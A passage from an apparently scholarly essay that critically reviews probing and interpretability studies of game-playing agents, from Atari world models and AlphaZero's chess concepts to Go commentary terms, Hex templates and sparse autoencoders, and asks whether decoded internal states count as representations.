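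One of Norton's agents finished at +18.8 in Pong with only three of the 64 units in its first trained layer still active. Norton also checked whether the units counted as active are the ones an agent plays with, and this check failed in three experiments, so the count of active units needs some caution. A layer with so few active units passes on too little information to be a general-purpose description of the screen, however well the agent plays.

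In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) had already questioned the usefulness of position labels, because earlier probing studies never showed that agents with better probe scores played better. They propose probing for the reward in the current state, or for the action an expert would take there. Across encoders pretrained in different ways, the reward probe's score correlated strongly with how well agents built on those encoders played nine Atari games. The reward probe is a better test for predicting performance, but it doesn't show whether the agent keeps track of the ball.

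A later study gives more support to the idea that a trained Atari agent represents object positions. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) examined a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates a return for each button press. They mainly wanted to compare the network with the brains of people playing the same games in a scanner, and they fed it the frames from those people's games. For Pong, they hand-labelled the positions of the ball and both paddles, along with the ball's velocity. They then measured how far apart pairs of frames were in these labels and in a layer's activations.

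If a layer is organised around the objects, the two sets of distances should agree. They had correlations of 0.53 and 0.55 in the last two hidden layers, compared with 0.058 for the raw pixels. Cross and colleagues conclude that the later layers realign their axes to code for the objects.

This need not contradict the PPO result, since both the agent and the measure were different. Distances can agree moderately well even when no single position can be decoded to the pixel. The contrast with raw pixels shows only that the network rearranges its input. To tell whether training caused the rearrangement, one would need to measure the same correlation in an untrained network, as the 0.44 result showed.

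Evidence from outside Atari also hints that reward alone may not be enough to produce structured spatial representations. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied PPO agents with a memory that carries over from step to step, in a survival game where they had to find food and drink. The agents were also trained to predict their own position, and when the researchers removed this objective, the structured spatial representations disappeared.

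### Ball positions in world models

Training a network to predict the next screen puts more direct pressure on it to represent where objects are than training it to choose moves. Some agents include a world model, and their policies train on its predictions instead of in the real game. But the policy still has its own parameters and training signal.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, in Breakout and Pong, using labels from the console's memory. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens, each chosen from 512 learned codes. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, then predicts the tokens of the next frame. DIAMOND generates the next frame by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

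The probes were linear regressions on 10,000 frames per game, scored by R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A perfect probe scores 1. One that always outputs the average position scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. The figures for Breakout come from the best layer of each model:

| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
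|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| An untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |

In Pong, which has no bricks to clutter the screen, the probes predicted the ball's position much more accurately, with R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

These numbers are far higher than the F1 scores, but the two aren't directly comparable because R² gives credit for near misses. If the ball's horizontal position has a standard deviation of 40 pixels, an R² of 0.85 corresponds to a typical error of about 15 pixels. A 256-way classifier with errors of that size would get almost every frame wrong.

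The near-perfect results for the paddle and the game score can't be credited to the world models, because a probe on the raw pixels does equally well. The ball is more informative, but I would not read much into the gap between 0.85 and −1.21. An R² so far below zero on unseen frames usually means that the probe fitted accidental patterns in its training frames, which doesn't show that the information is absent. Zhang's probes also scored about −0.5 when the labels were randomly shuffled among the frames. This guards against some errors in the procedure, but it is a weaker check than a control task. Shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to new frames, so even a probe that could memorise a great deal would fail on them.

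Zhang also located where the ball's position becomes decodable. In IRIS, a probe of the component that compresses single frames already scores 0.83 for the horizontal position. The ten transformer layers, which learn how the game unfolds, raise this by only 0.02, though they may add other information, such as the ball's direction, that a probe for single frames would miss. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a small neural network scored 0.91, so whether that layer "encodes" the ball depends on which type of probe we accept.

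To test whether IRIS uses the decoded information in Breakout, Zhang shifted a middle layer's activations along the probe's direction for the ball or the paddle. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the representations. But a larger shift in almost any direction that affects the output would change the output more. The measurement also doesn't show whether the predictions changed in the right way, for example by placing the ball further to the right.

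*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether editing a world model's activations made its predictions more accurate. It tested three world models, including DIAMOND, on three tasks outside Atari. In Crafter, a survival game, an edit calculated from a probe improved DIAMOND's immediate prediction by 0.89 percentage points, while replacing the same activations with those computed from the real next screen improved it by 15.23 points. The probe's direction therefore recovered little of the correction possible at that layer. Probe-based edits did better in a few other combinations of model and task, and made predictions less accurate in some. A probe that reads a fact accurately from a network may therefore give a poor direction for editing that fact.

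### Strong Pong agents with weak world models

A world model could contain the ball's position and still mispredict its movement. To test such predictions, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five agents that learn with the help of world models and froze each world model at the end of training. When they let a separately trained Pong player act inside the frozen models, the generated games had obvious errors. Balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-air, a paddle disappeared, and in one model the paddle did not respond properly to the player's actions.

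They then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen world model and had it play real Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21:

| Agent | Score of the original policy | Score of a new policy trained in the frozen world model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five original agents were strong, but no new policy trained in one of their world models played even moderately well. The fifth agent, DreamerV3, was itself losing. Each row comes from a single training run, but the pattern extends beyond Pong. Across a standard set of 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the originals in 22 to 26, depending on the agent. Lu and colleagues left DIAMOND out of this wider test because it requires so much computation.

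Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn to play well with a poor world model because the model never has to be accurate everywhere at once. During normal training, the agent keeps playing the real game and the world model keeps adjusting to the latest frames, so the model only has to be roughly right about situations close to those the current policy reaches. A new policy trained in the finished model starts out playing badly, and the model no longer fits that kind of play. To test this explanation, they froze the world models partway through training and let the policies continue learning. The performance of DreamerV3 and DIAMOND declined, as expected. TWISTER declined less, Simulus did not decline, and STORM showed no clear trend, so the explanation is at most partial.

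The ball's small size seems to be another part of the reason. When Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the patch of screen around the ball, policies trained inside the frozen models improved by 5.8 to 12 points for four of the five architectures. This fits Anand and colleagues' explanation that small objects are hard to decode because a network can ignore their few pixels with little increase in its loss, unless something in training emphasizes them.

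Yet Zhang decoded the ball's position from DIAMOND's Pong model with an R² of 0.98. The two studies used different copies of the model, but both findings could be true of a single copy, because decoding the ball's position from a real frame does not test what the model predicts from that frame. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show the difference in CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole. They gave a planner the exact state of the cart and pole but added noise to the rule that predicts the next state. Probes recovered the state perfectly at every noise level, but the planner's reward fell.

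They found a related problem in world models trained on CartPole and two other simple control tasks. Two kinds of agent earned high rewards even though their world models' predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. Positions were easy to decode, with errors mostly between 0 and 7% of those of a probe trained on shuffled targets. Velocity errors were 3 to 22% of that baseline, and were clearly higher for models that worked from pixels than for those that received the true state. A model that has a ball's position right but its velocity wrong will misplace the ball in the next frame.

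Success semantics applies only to states that help cause an agent's actions, so it also matters which part of the agent contains the decodable state. Zhang decoded the ball from activations in DIAMOND's world model, but the policy takes images as its input and does not consult the world model when it plays real Pong. Those activations therefore cause none of its moves, and they affect play only indirectly, through the practice games that shaped the policy during training. To apply the theory during play, we would have to find states in the policy itself that track the ball, and the evidence for such states in Atari policies is still limited.

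## Decoding human concepts from chess, Go and Hex networks

Probing studies of board games come closer to providing the evidence required for success semantics, because they probe the same networks that choose the moves. The main studies, published in 2021 and 2022, cover AlphaZero's chess network, two Go networks and an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex. They tested whether the networks' activations encode concepts that human players talk about, such as threats, king safety and walls of stones.

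### Concepts from a chess engine

To probe for king safety, a researcher needs a number that measures how safe the king is in each position. McGrath and colleagues got many of their numbers from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that evaluates positions with formulas its programmers wrote. Stockfish's total score for a position combines separate scores for material (the pieces each side has left), mobility, king safety, threats and other features. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish and wrote 116 of their own, including yes-or-no facts such as whether the side to move can capture the enemy queen.

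The positions came from 100,000 human games. After removing duplicates, McGrath's team fitted a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this for versions of the network saved at different points in a million steps of training. They scored each probe on 30,000 positions it had not seen. For concepts with numerical values the score is r², the measure Zhang used for the ball in Breakout. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the positive and negative examples and rescaled the accuracy:

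score = 2 × accuracy − 1

Guessing therefore scores 0, and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

To check that high scores came from what the network had learned, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw input, which shows how much of a concept a weighted sum can extract without the network. They also probed the network before training, when its weights were random, because a layer contains more than twice as many numbers as the input and a probe might do better on it for that reason alone. Finally, they replaced the concept values with random ones, and the probes scored zero at every layer. Like Zhang's shuffled labels, this is a weaker check than the other two.

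Many concepts scored low both on the raw input and in the untrained network, so their higher scores in the trained network result from training.

### Why a higher score cannot mean more information

Because of the data processing inequality, a layer with a higher score cannot contain more information about the concept than the board does. Write I(c; z) for the mutual information between a concept c and some set of numbers z, which is the number of bits by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about c. Since each layer's activations z_d depend only on the input z₀,

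I(c; z_d) ≤ I(c; z₀)

The score can still rise from layer to layer, because a linear probe cannot use all the information in its input. Suppose, in a toy version of chess, that a rook and an enemy queen each stand on either the a-file or the b-file, with nothing between them if they share a file. The rook attacks the queen exactly when they do. Let r be 1 if the rook is on the a-file and 0 if it is on the b-file, and define q in the same way for the queen:

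| r | q | Is the queen attacked? | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | w₁ + w₂ + b |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | b |
| 1 | 0 | No | w₁ + b |
| 0 | 1 | No | w₂ + b |

A linear probe would need weights that make the sum positive in both "yes" rows and negative in both "no" rows. The two "yes" sums add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the two "no" sums. This total cannot be both positive and negative, so no such weights exist. A linear probe therefore cannot compute whether the queen is attacked from r and q, even though these two numbers completely determine the answer.

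Now suppose one unit computes the product m = r × q. The expression 1 − r − q + 2m equals 1 when the queen is attacked and 0 when she isn't, so a linear probe that also receives m gets every case right. The unit makes the attack easy to extract without adding any information, since m depends only on r and q.

Predictive V-information is a precise measure of this accessibility. It counts only the information that an observer can extract with a limited set of functions, and a network can increase it. McGrath and colleagues explain that when those functions are linear, the measure is proportional to the r² of the best one. A rise in r² from one layer to the next therefore shows that the network has done part of the calculation of the concept. This is relevant to how the network might use the concept, because its next layer also begins by taking weighted sums, though that layer may give even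 a perfectly accessible concept zero weight.

### When the concepts appear, and where they fade

For many concepts, the probes scored poorly at every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, scores rose steeply through the early layers and typically levelled off after the tenth layer. McGrath and colleagues report an r² above 0.75 for the probe of Stockfish's total score. They plot the results for threats, material, king safety and mobility, which makes it easier to see when in training and at which layers each concept can be decoded than to read off exact scores.

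The levelling-off suggests that the network does most of the computation relevant to these concepts in its first ten layers. But the score for one concept, whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, keeps rising through the network, perhaps because it depends on what the opponent could do next and so takes more computation.

Some probe scores rise and then fall during training. For example, after about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score becomes harder to predict from the later layers. Those layers might discard the information or keep it in a form that a linear probe cannot extract, and the probe's score doesn't distinguish between the two.

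The probe's score for threats rises during training and then declines as AlphaZero gets stronger. Another possible explanation for this decline is that the network has developed a measure of threats that differs from Stockfish's. If AlphaZero's measure is better, its activations could become more accurate about real threats while the probe's score gets worse.

McGrath and colleagues found a clear case of this kind of disagreement in the probe's largest errors. They took the probe for Stockfish's total score at the tenth layer of the fully trained network and examined the worst 0.05% of its predictions, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

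They suggest that Stockfish's formula can ignore an exchange under way because its search automatically continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the coming capture.

The tenth layer's activations are badly wrong in these 12 positions if they represent Stockfish's score, but they may be more accurate than Stockfish's formula if they represent who is likely to win. Probing cannot show which of these they represent, because the researcher chooses the concept before fitting the probe. Finding positions where the probe's output differs from the label is therefore not enough to show that a network misrepresents something.

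A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with its target, a problem that McGrath and colleagues discuss as confounding. In human games, for example, the side with more pieces often has more available moves, so a probe for mobility could get part of its score from activations that encode material. Removing duplicate positions or testing on new positions from the same kind of game doesn't help, because material and mobility are still correlated in those positions.

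### From concepts to AlphaZero's evaluations

Decoding material from a middle layer leaves open whether material affects the network's output. To study this, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from a handful of human concepts:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1, the range of the value estimate. Each weight measures how strongly the estimate varies with one concept when the others stay the same.

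They first used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights had moved close to the conventional chess piece values, which nobody had given AlphaZero.

They then used six of Stockfish's broader scores. The weights for material and space differed clearly from zero after only 2,000 steps, while those for king safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000. The weights for these last three grew substantially from about 32,000 steps, when the probes' scores for the same concepts also rose sharply. The imbalance score, which rates particular combinations of pieces, never had much weight. Probes could decode it from early layers but not from the last one, which is consistent with it having little direct effect on the value estimate.

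Vladimir Kramnik's assessment of AlphaZero's games supports this order. Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the paper, studied games between versions from different stages of training before he had seen the other results. The version trained for 32,000 steps won all 100 of its games against the 16,000-step version, which Kramnik thought had only a crude grasp of what pieces were worth. The 64,000-step version won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost one, and Kramnik thought the main difference between those two was in king safety.

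These findings make it more plausible that AlphaZero's network uses something like material and king safety, but they don't prove it. The formula for the value estimate takes its concept values from Stockfish, not from the network's activations, so it would fit equally well however the network arrived at its estimate. McGrath's team acknowledge that concept-based methods like theirs "only represent correlation and not causation". They avoided causal methods because those would have required assuming a causal structure that might not match the network's.

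Their list of concepts also covers only part of what the network computes. Most scores plateau after the early layers, which they take as a sign that the later layers compute something that is not on the list. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* has since taken the reverse approach, searching the network for concepts that human players lack.

### Words from Go commentary

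Many Go concepts have no agreed formula comparable to Stockfish's formulas for chess concepts. *Sente*, for example, roughly means having the initiative, and players use the word confidently without a precise definition. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, therefore took their labels from people's written comments on games.

Researchers collected 10,000 Go games that volunteers had reviewed move by move for weaker players. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards came with 458,182 comments. For each of the 30 most common Go terms, the researchers fitted linear probes to predict, from a network's activations, whether the comment on a position contained that term. They also wrote rules to detect four patterns directly on the board: walls, cuts, eyes (empty points that one colour surrounds) and ladders.

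One of their two networks learned by imitating moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a strong amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, an open-source agent trained by reinforcement learning in much the same way as AlphaZero. The imitation network might have picked up human concepts from the human moves it copied, so ELF OpenGo is the more informative of the two.

Tomlin's team scored the probes by ROC AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen position whose comment mentions the term than to one whose comment doesn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the best layer's score for some of the terms.

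| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Established local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | Stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
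| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Force | Demand an immediate answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |

A low score here may be due to the comments. Reviewers often leave a wall or an eye unmentioned because both players can see it, and they mention things that never happened in the game. The probes did far better when the labels came from rules applied to the board. Scores for the four patterns averaged 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms in comments.

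High scores also need careful interpretation, because a probe could predict "fuseki" fairly well just from how few stones are on the board. As a control, Tomlin and colleagues fitted probes for 60 ordinary words, which were much harder to predict on the whole. But "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than nearly all the Go terms. They think this is because the word tends to occur alongside certain Go concepts. That explanation is reasonable, and it also applies to the Go terms. A probe for "pincer" predicts when a reviewer will write the word, which is related to, but different from, whether there is a pincer on the board.

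The two networks' scores were very similar across words, with a correlation of 0.97. Some words are easier to predict from a Go position than others, which alone would raise the correlation, so it is weak evidence that the network trained on human moves and the one trained by reinforcement learning had learned the same concepts. A comparison with an untrained network is more useful, and terms were significantly easier to decode from the trained imitation network than from a copy with random weights.

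The board patterns were easiest to decode from early layers, and the terms from middle to late layers. Tomlin's team take this as a sign that the later layers encode the more abstract ideas that reviewers write about. The result may also arise because the comments discuss moves, and later layers are closer to where the network chooses a move.

Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns to decode. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group while the other keeps extending it, often across the board, so a stone far from the start can decide the outcome. The imitation network often misplayed ladders, and probes for ladders scored lower on its activations than on ELF OpenGo's. Tomlin's team offer this as an anecdote and suggest that future work might use probes to predict such mistakes.

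### Acting on a concept in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested what they could decode from a Hex agent's network and how the agent played. In Hex, two players take turns filling six-sided cells, each trying to build an unbroken chain between their own two edges of the board. Pieces never move and no game ends in a draw. The agent combined tree search with an eight-layer network and played on a 9-by-9 board.

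Hex players learn a set of useful templates. The simplest is the bridge, which is two pieces of the same colour that do not touch but have two empty cells between them, each adjacent to both pieces. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the owner fills the other and connects the pieces. The study covered nine concepts. Seven help a player connect pieces or stop the opponent from doing so. The other two concern cells that players should leave empty. A *dead* cell cannot affect the result whoever fills it, and a *captured* cell effectively belongs to one side already.

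For each concept, Lovering's team generated 2,500 partly random boards. Such boards rarely occur in real games, but they let the team control what differs between examples. In the negative examples, the team scattered the template's pieces around the board, so a probe could not succeed by counting pieces.

They also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks by applying the same random rearrangement to the cells of every board and fitting new probes to the network's activations for the rearranged boards. These boards contain the same information as the originals, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. Selectivity here is the difference in probe accuracy between the real boards and the rearranged ones.

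The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. To test bridges, the experimenters connected a bridge to the agent's edges, gave the opponent a nearly complete chain, and had the opponent fill one of the bridge's two empty cells. The agent could win only by filling the other. To test dead and captured cells, they let the agent play the game out against itself and checked whether it ever filled such a cell.

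By the end of training, the agent used all seven connecting and blocking concepts to win, and most were decodable with high selectivity. But tests of whether the agent used a concept and tests of whether the concept could be decoded gave different results in several cases.

The agent's behaviour began to improve before the probes' accuracy did, and the agent with tree search was ahead of the policy network alone. Lovering and colleagues suggest that search finds the winning replies and the network learns them later in training. On these boards a wrong reply loses the game, which search can detect by trying it. The full agent can therefore respond correctly to an attack on a bridge before its network has any internal state that identifies bridges.

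The agent passed the behavioural tests for ladders, which also occur in Hex, even though selectivity was low. The probes were accurate on both the real boards and the rearranged ones, possibly because ladders run along the edges of the board and have few possible arrangements, which makes them easy to recognise even after the cells have been moved. The low selectivity means that the probes give little evidence about what the network has learned, so it does not show that the network lacks the concept.

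The agent did worst with dead and captured cells, which it should have left empty. Probes could decode these cells, though less well than the other concepts, and the fully trained agent still played in them in 25% of the tests. This is probably because its training rewarded winning regardless of how long it took, so a wasted move did not reduce its reward when it was certain to win. In one position where nearly every move had an estimated value above 0.98, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

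This makes success semantics hard to apply. If the agent's goal is to win and the game is already won, filling a dead cell is not a failure. An internal state could carry accurate information about dead cells without affecting the agent's success on these boards, so we couldn't use the agent's behaviour there to assign that state the truth condition "this cell is dead". If we stipulated that the goal was to win quickly, the same moves would count as mistakes.

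The successful tests also leave open whether an internal state is about bridges or about the opponent's imminent win. On every board that tested a connecting or blocking concept, the right move also stopped the opponent from completing a chain. Lovering and colleagues point out that the agent could have passed by following a single rule, "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain". Its performance varied somewhat between concepts, which suggests that the templates mattered too.

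The best layers for decoding a template also depended on whether completing it would win immediately. Probes did best on the final layers when it would, and on the middle layers when the template was useful but not yet decisive. One explanation is that an immediate win bears directly on the next move, which the network computes from its last layer. Another is that recognising such a win requires information from the whole board and therefore more layers of computation.

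Neither the probes nor the behavioural tests show that a decoded state causes the agent's moves. Lovering's team did not check whether the agent misplayed a bridge on the same boards where its network failed to represent one. Their results therefore do not show whether a missed bridge came from a false internal state, the absence of any such state, or a later part of the network that did not use the state.

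## Concepts the networks form for themselves

The probes in the chess, Go and Hex studies could find only concepts that researchers had chosen in advance. A probe for one of these concepts can also score well when the network represents a different, overlapping concept.

Take two invented chess concepts. The queen is *attacked* if an enemy piece could capture her on the next move, and she is *at risk* if that capture would win material. An attacked queen is not at risk when, for example, her attacker is the enemy queen and a friendly piece guards her, because the capture would only lead to an even exchange. Suppose 1,000 positions from ordinary games divide up like this:

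| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 450 | 50 |
| Not attacked | 0 | 500 |

The two concepts agree on 950 positions, or 95%. Suppose one network tracks only whether the queen is at risk, and does so perfectly, while another tracks whether it is attacked but makes random mistakes in 5% of positions. A probe for "attacked" will be right 95% of the time on both networks, and testing more positions from ordinary games won't distinguish them.

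The two networks differ only in where the probe makes errors. For the network that tracks risk, every error is in a position where the queen is attacked but safe, while the errors for the other network are scattered. A researcher could test the probe on many positions where the queen is attacked but safe, but only after thinking of risk as an alternative concept. As with AlphaZero's disagreements with Stockfish, the probe's errors are not necessarily errors by the network.

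Other methods begin with the network's activations or outputs and leave the naming until afterwards.

### Splitting activations into parts

McGrath and colleagues tried one such method, non-negative matrix factorisation, on AlphaZero's chess network. The method approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns, each multiplied by a weight of zero or more. If a layer had three channels, for example, the activations (4, 2, 3) on one square could be written as 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1). An algorithm adjusts the patterns and weights until the sums come close to the real activations across many positions. A researcher can then mark the squares where one pattern has a large weight and look for what they have in common.

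Some of the patterns in AlphaZero were related to its choice of move. They also showed the set of possible moves building up over several layers. This fits the architecture, in which each step combines information only from neighbouring squares, so information takes many steps to cross a bishop's long diagonal. McGrath and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary. Different sets of patterns can also fit the same activations. For example, a single pattern (4, 2, 3) with a weight of 1 would fit the invented square just as well.

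Most recent work uses sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a layer's activations h into a list of features f, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the W's and b's to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second pushes all but a few features to zero for each position. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one recognisable thing, which they can identify from the positions that activate it most.

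Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, applied the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. The autoencoder compared positions from the line of play the search preferred with positions from inferior lines. One feature seemed to concern the safety of pieces and another threats by rooks, but Poupart chose these examples by hand. In a broader check, a linear classifier used the features to judge whether a position came from a preferred or an inferior line, and its F1 score was only 0.578. Random guessing would score 0.5 if the two kinds of position were equally common.

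Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, reduced the problem of hand-picked examples. Their chess networks are transformers that process the board as 64 separate squares, so they could tell on which square a feature was active. They trained a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but uses sparse features to predict the output of part of a layer from its input. They annotated the first 20 features from each of two layers, which is close to a random sample of the 8,192 because the features are in arbitrary order.

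Many features matched familiar tactics, such as pins and forks (attacks on two pieces at once), and were most active on the squares involved. Others looked meaningless in a list of positions but became clear once Monroe and colleagues saw which square had activated them.

However, the network they analysed was an early version of MAIA-3, which learned to predict people's moves in online games. Like the imitation network for Go, it may have picked up its concepts from people. A sister network, Leela-CF, learned from games that Leela Chess Zero played against itself. A transcoder trained on Leela-CF would provide better evidence of the concepts a network can learn from chess without imitating people.

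### A game with a known hidden rule

Nobody knows which concepts a chess network forms for itself, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found them. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a much simpler game in which they knew what the agent had to work out. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent moves coloured shapes into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move according to a rule the agent never sees. There were two possible rules. R₁ sends circles to bucket 0 and triangles to bucket 3, while R₂ sends circles to bucket 1 and triangles to bucket 2. The rules also differ on where stars and squares go, so one move is enough to reveal which rule applies.

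The agent was a transformer trained first to imitate a scripted program's successful moves and then with reinforcement learning. In one episode under R₁, it put a triangle in bucket 2, and after that move was rejected, it put a triangle in bucket 3. The features associated with bucket 2 were active on the rejected move, and those associated with bucket 3 were active on the next one.

To measure this more generally, Tan and colleagues selected the features that were reliable signs of each shape or bucket. At least one of a bucket's features was active every time the agent chose that bucket, compared with 79% of the time for shapes. But when any of a bucket's features was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51% of the time on average.

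The study relies on human labels more than its method might suggest. Tan and colleagues chose eight concepts in advance, four shapes and four buckets, and scored the features against them. They also trained the autoencoder partly to predict the agent's choices, which encourages features related to actions. The agent could see each object's colour, which neither rule uses. Scoring the features for colour too would help show whether the agent had come to favour the properties that the rules do use.

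One feature was most active when the agent began an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. Tan and colleagues connect it with the strategy of trying out one rule before getting any feedback. If the feature represents the guess that R₂ applies, it is false about half the time. But it might only register the move the agent is about to make, in which case a rejected move would not make it false. The positions that activate the feature are consistent with both interpretations.

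### Concepts behind AlphaZero's plans

Autoencoders produce thousands of features, and people must then decide which are interesting. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) automated more of this selection in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, to find concepts that AlphaZero had and human players lacked. They studied AlphaZero together with its tree search and looked for concepts that would explain why it preferred one plan to another.

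They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, the search provided a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

v·h⁺ₜ ≥ v·h⁻ₜ

at every step t, where h⁺ₜ and h⁻ₜ are a layer's activations t moves into the preferred line and an inferior line. If v stands for piece activity, for example, the preferred line keeps the pieces at least as active as the inferior line throughout. Some plans work by preventing something, and for those the inequality is reversed.

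They tested the method by running a version of it on concepts with human labels. In one late layer, the inequalities held for 99% of unseen examples when the concept was the presence of a type of piece, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and 76% for concepts from Stockfish.

The search for unlabelled concepts produced many vectors, some of which applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove the unsuitable ones:

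- **Teachability.** They found positions that exemplified the concept and took an earlier version of the network that chose AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this "student" to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It had to learn more from these examples than a student that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.
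- **Novelty.** They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. They kept a vector only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the main directions in the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors.

Together, the filters would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

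The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games with its activations on positions from human games. It does not measure what people know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could pass it. Schut and colleagues also point out that the activations for AlphaZero's games span more dimensions in this layer, 8,269 against 7,857 for the human games. They take this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain additional concepts, but it might only mean that AlphaZero reaches a wider variety of positions.

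### A test on four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all been among the world's strongest players. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first attempted the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

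| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the number of puzzles was small. Three players had 12 puzzles per phase and the fourth had 16, so their percentage scores correspond to a combined 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying and 24 out of 52 afterwards. The fourth grandmaster solved one more puzzle after studying than before.

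The bigger problem is that the test had no control group. The student networks had to learn more from a concept's examples than from random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions before the final puzzles. After a dozen examples, a strong player might notice that AlphaZero often prefers a quiet move to winning back material, and might then guess more of its moves correctly without learning any particular concept. The phases also used different puzzles, which Schut and colleagues acknowledge may have varied in difficulty.

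One concept shows how hard it is to say what the players learned. In one of its puzzles, White's bishop provokes a pawn move that weakens the area around Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. In another, White plans to gain space by advancing a pawn from in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles before studying it and in two of the four new puzzles afterwards.

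Schut and colleagues accept that players already know how to provoke weaknesses with a bishop, and suggest that the sacrifice may be what is new. To describe what the puzzles have in common, they calculated how strongly the concept's vector was related to vectors for human concepts, and found the strongest links to space and recapture. Their explanation of the vector therefore depends on human concepts, although the method found it without them.

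I think the results make it plausible that AlphaZero's choices follow regularities that experts can partly learn. They are much weaker evidence that each vector corresponds to one concept, or that the grandmasters learned that concept.

### Shapes in a Go network

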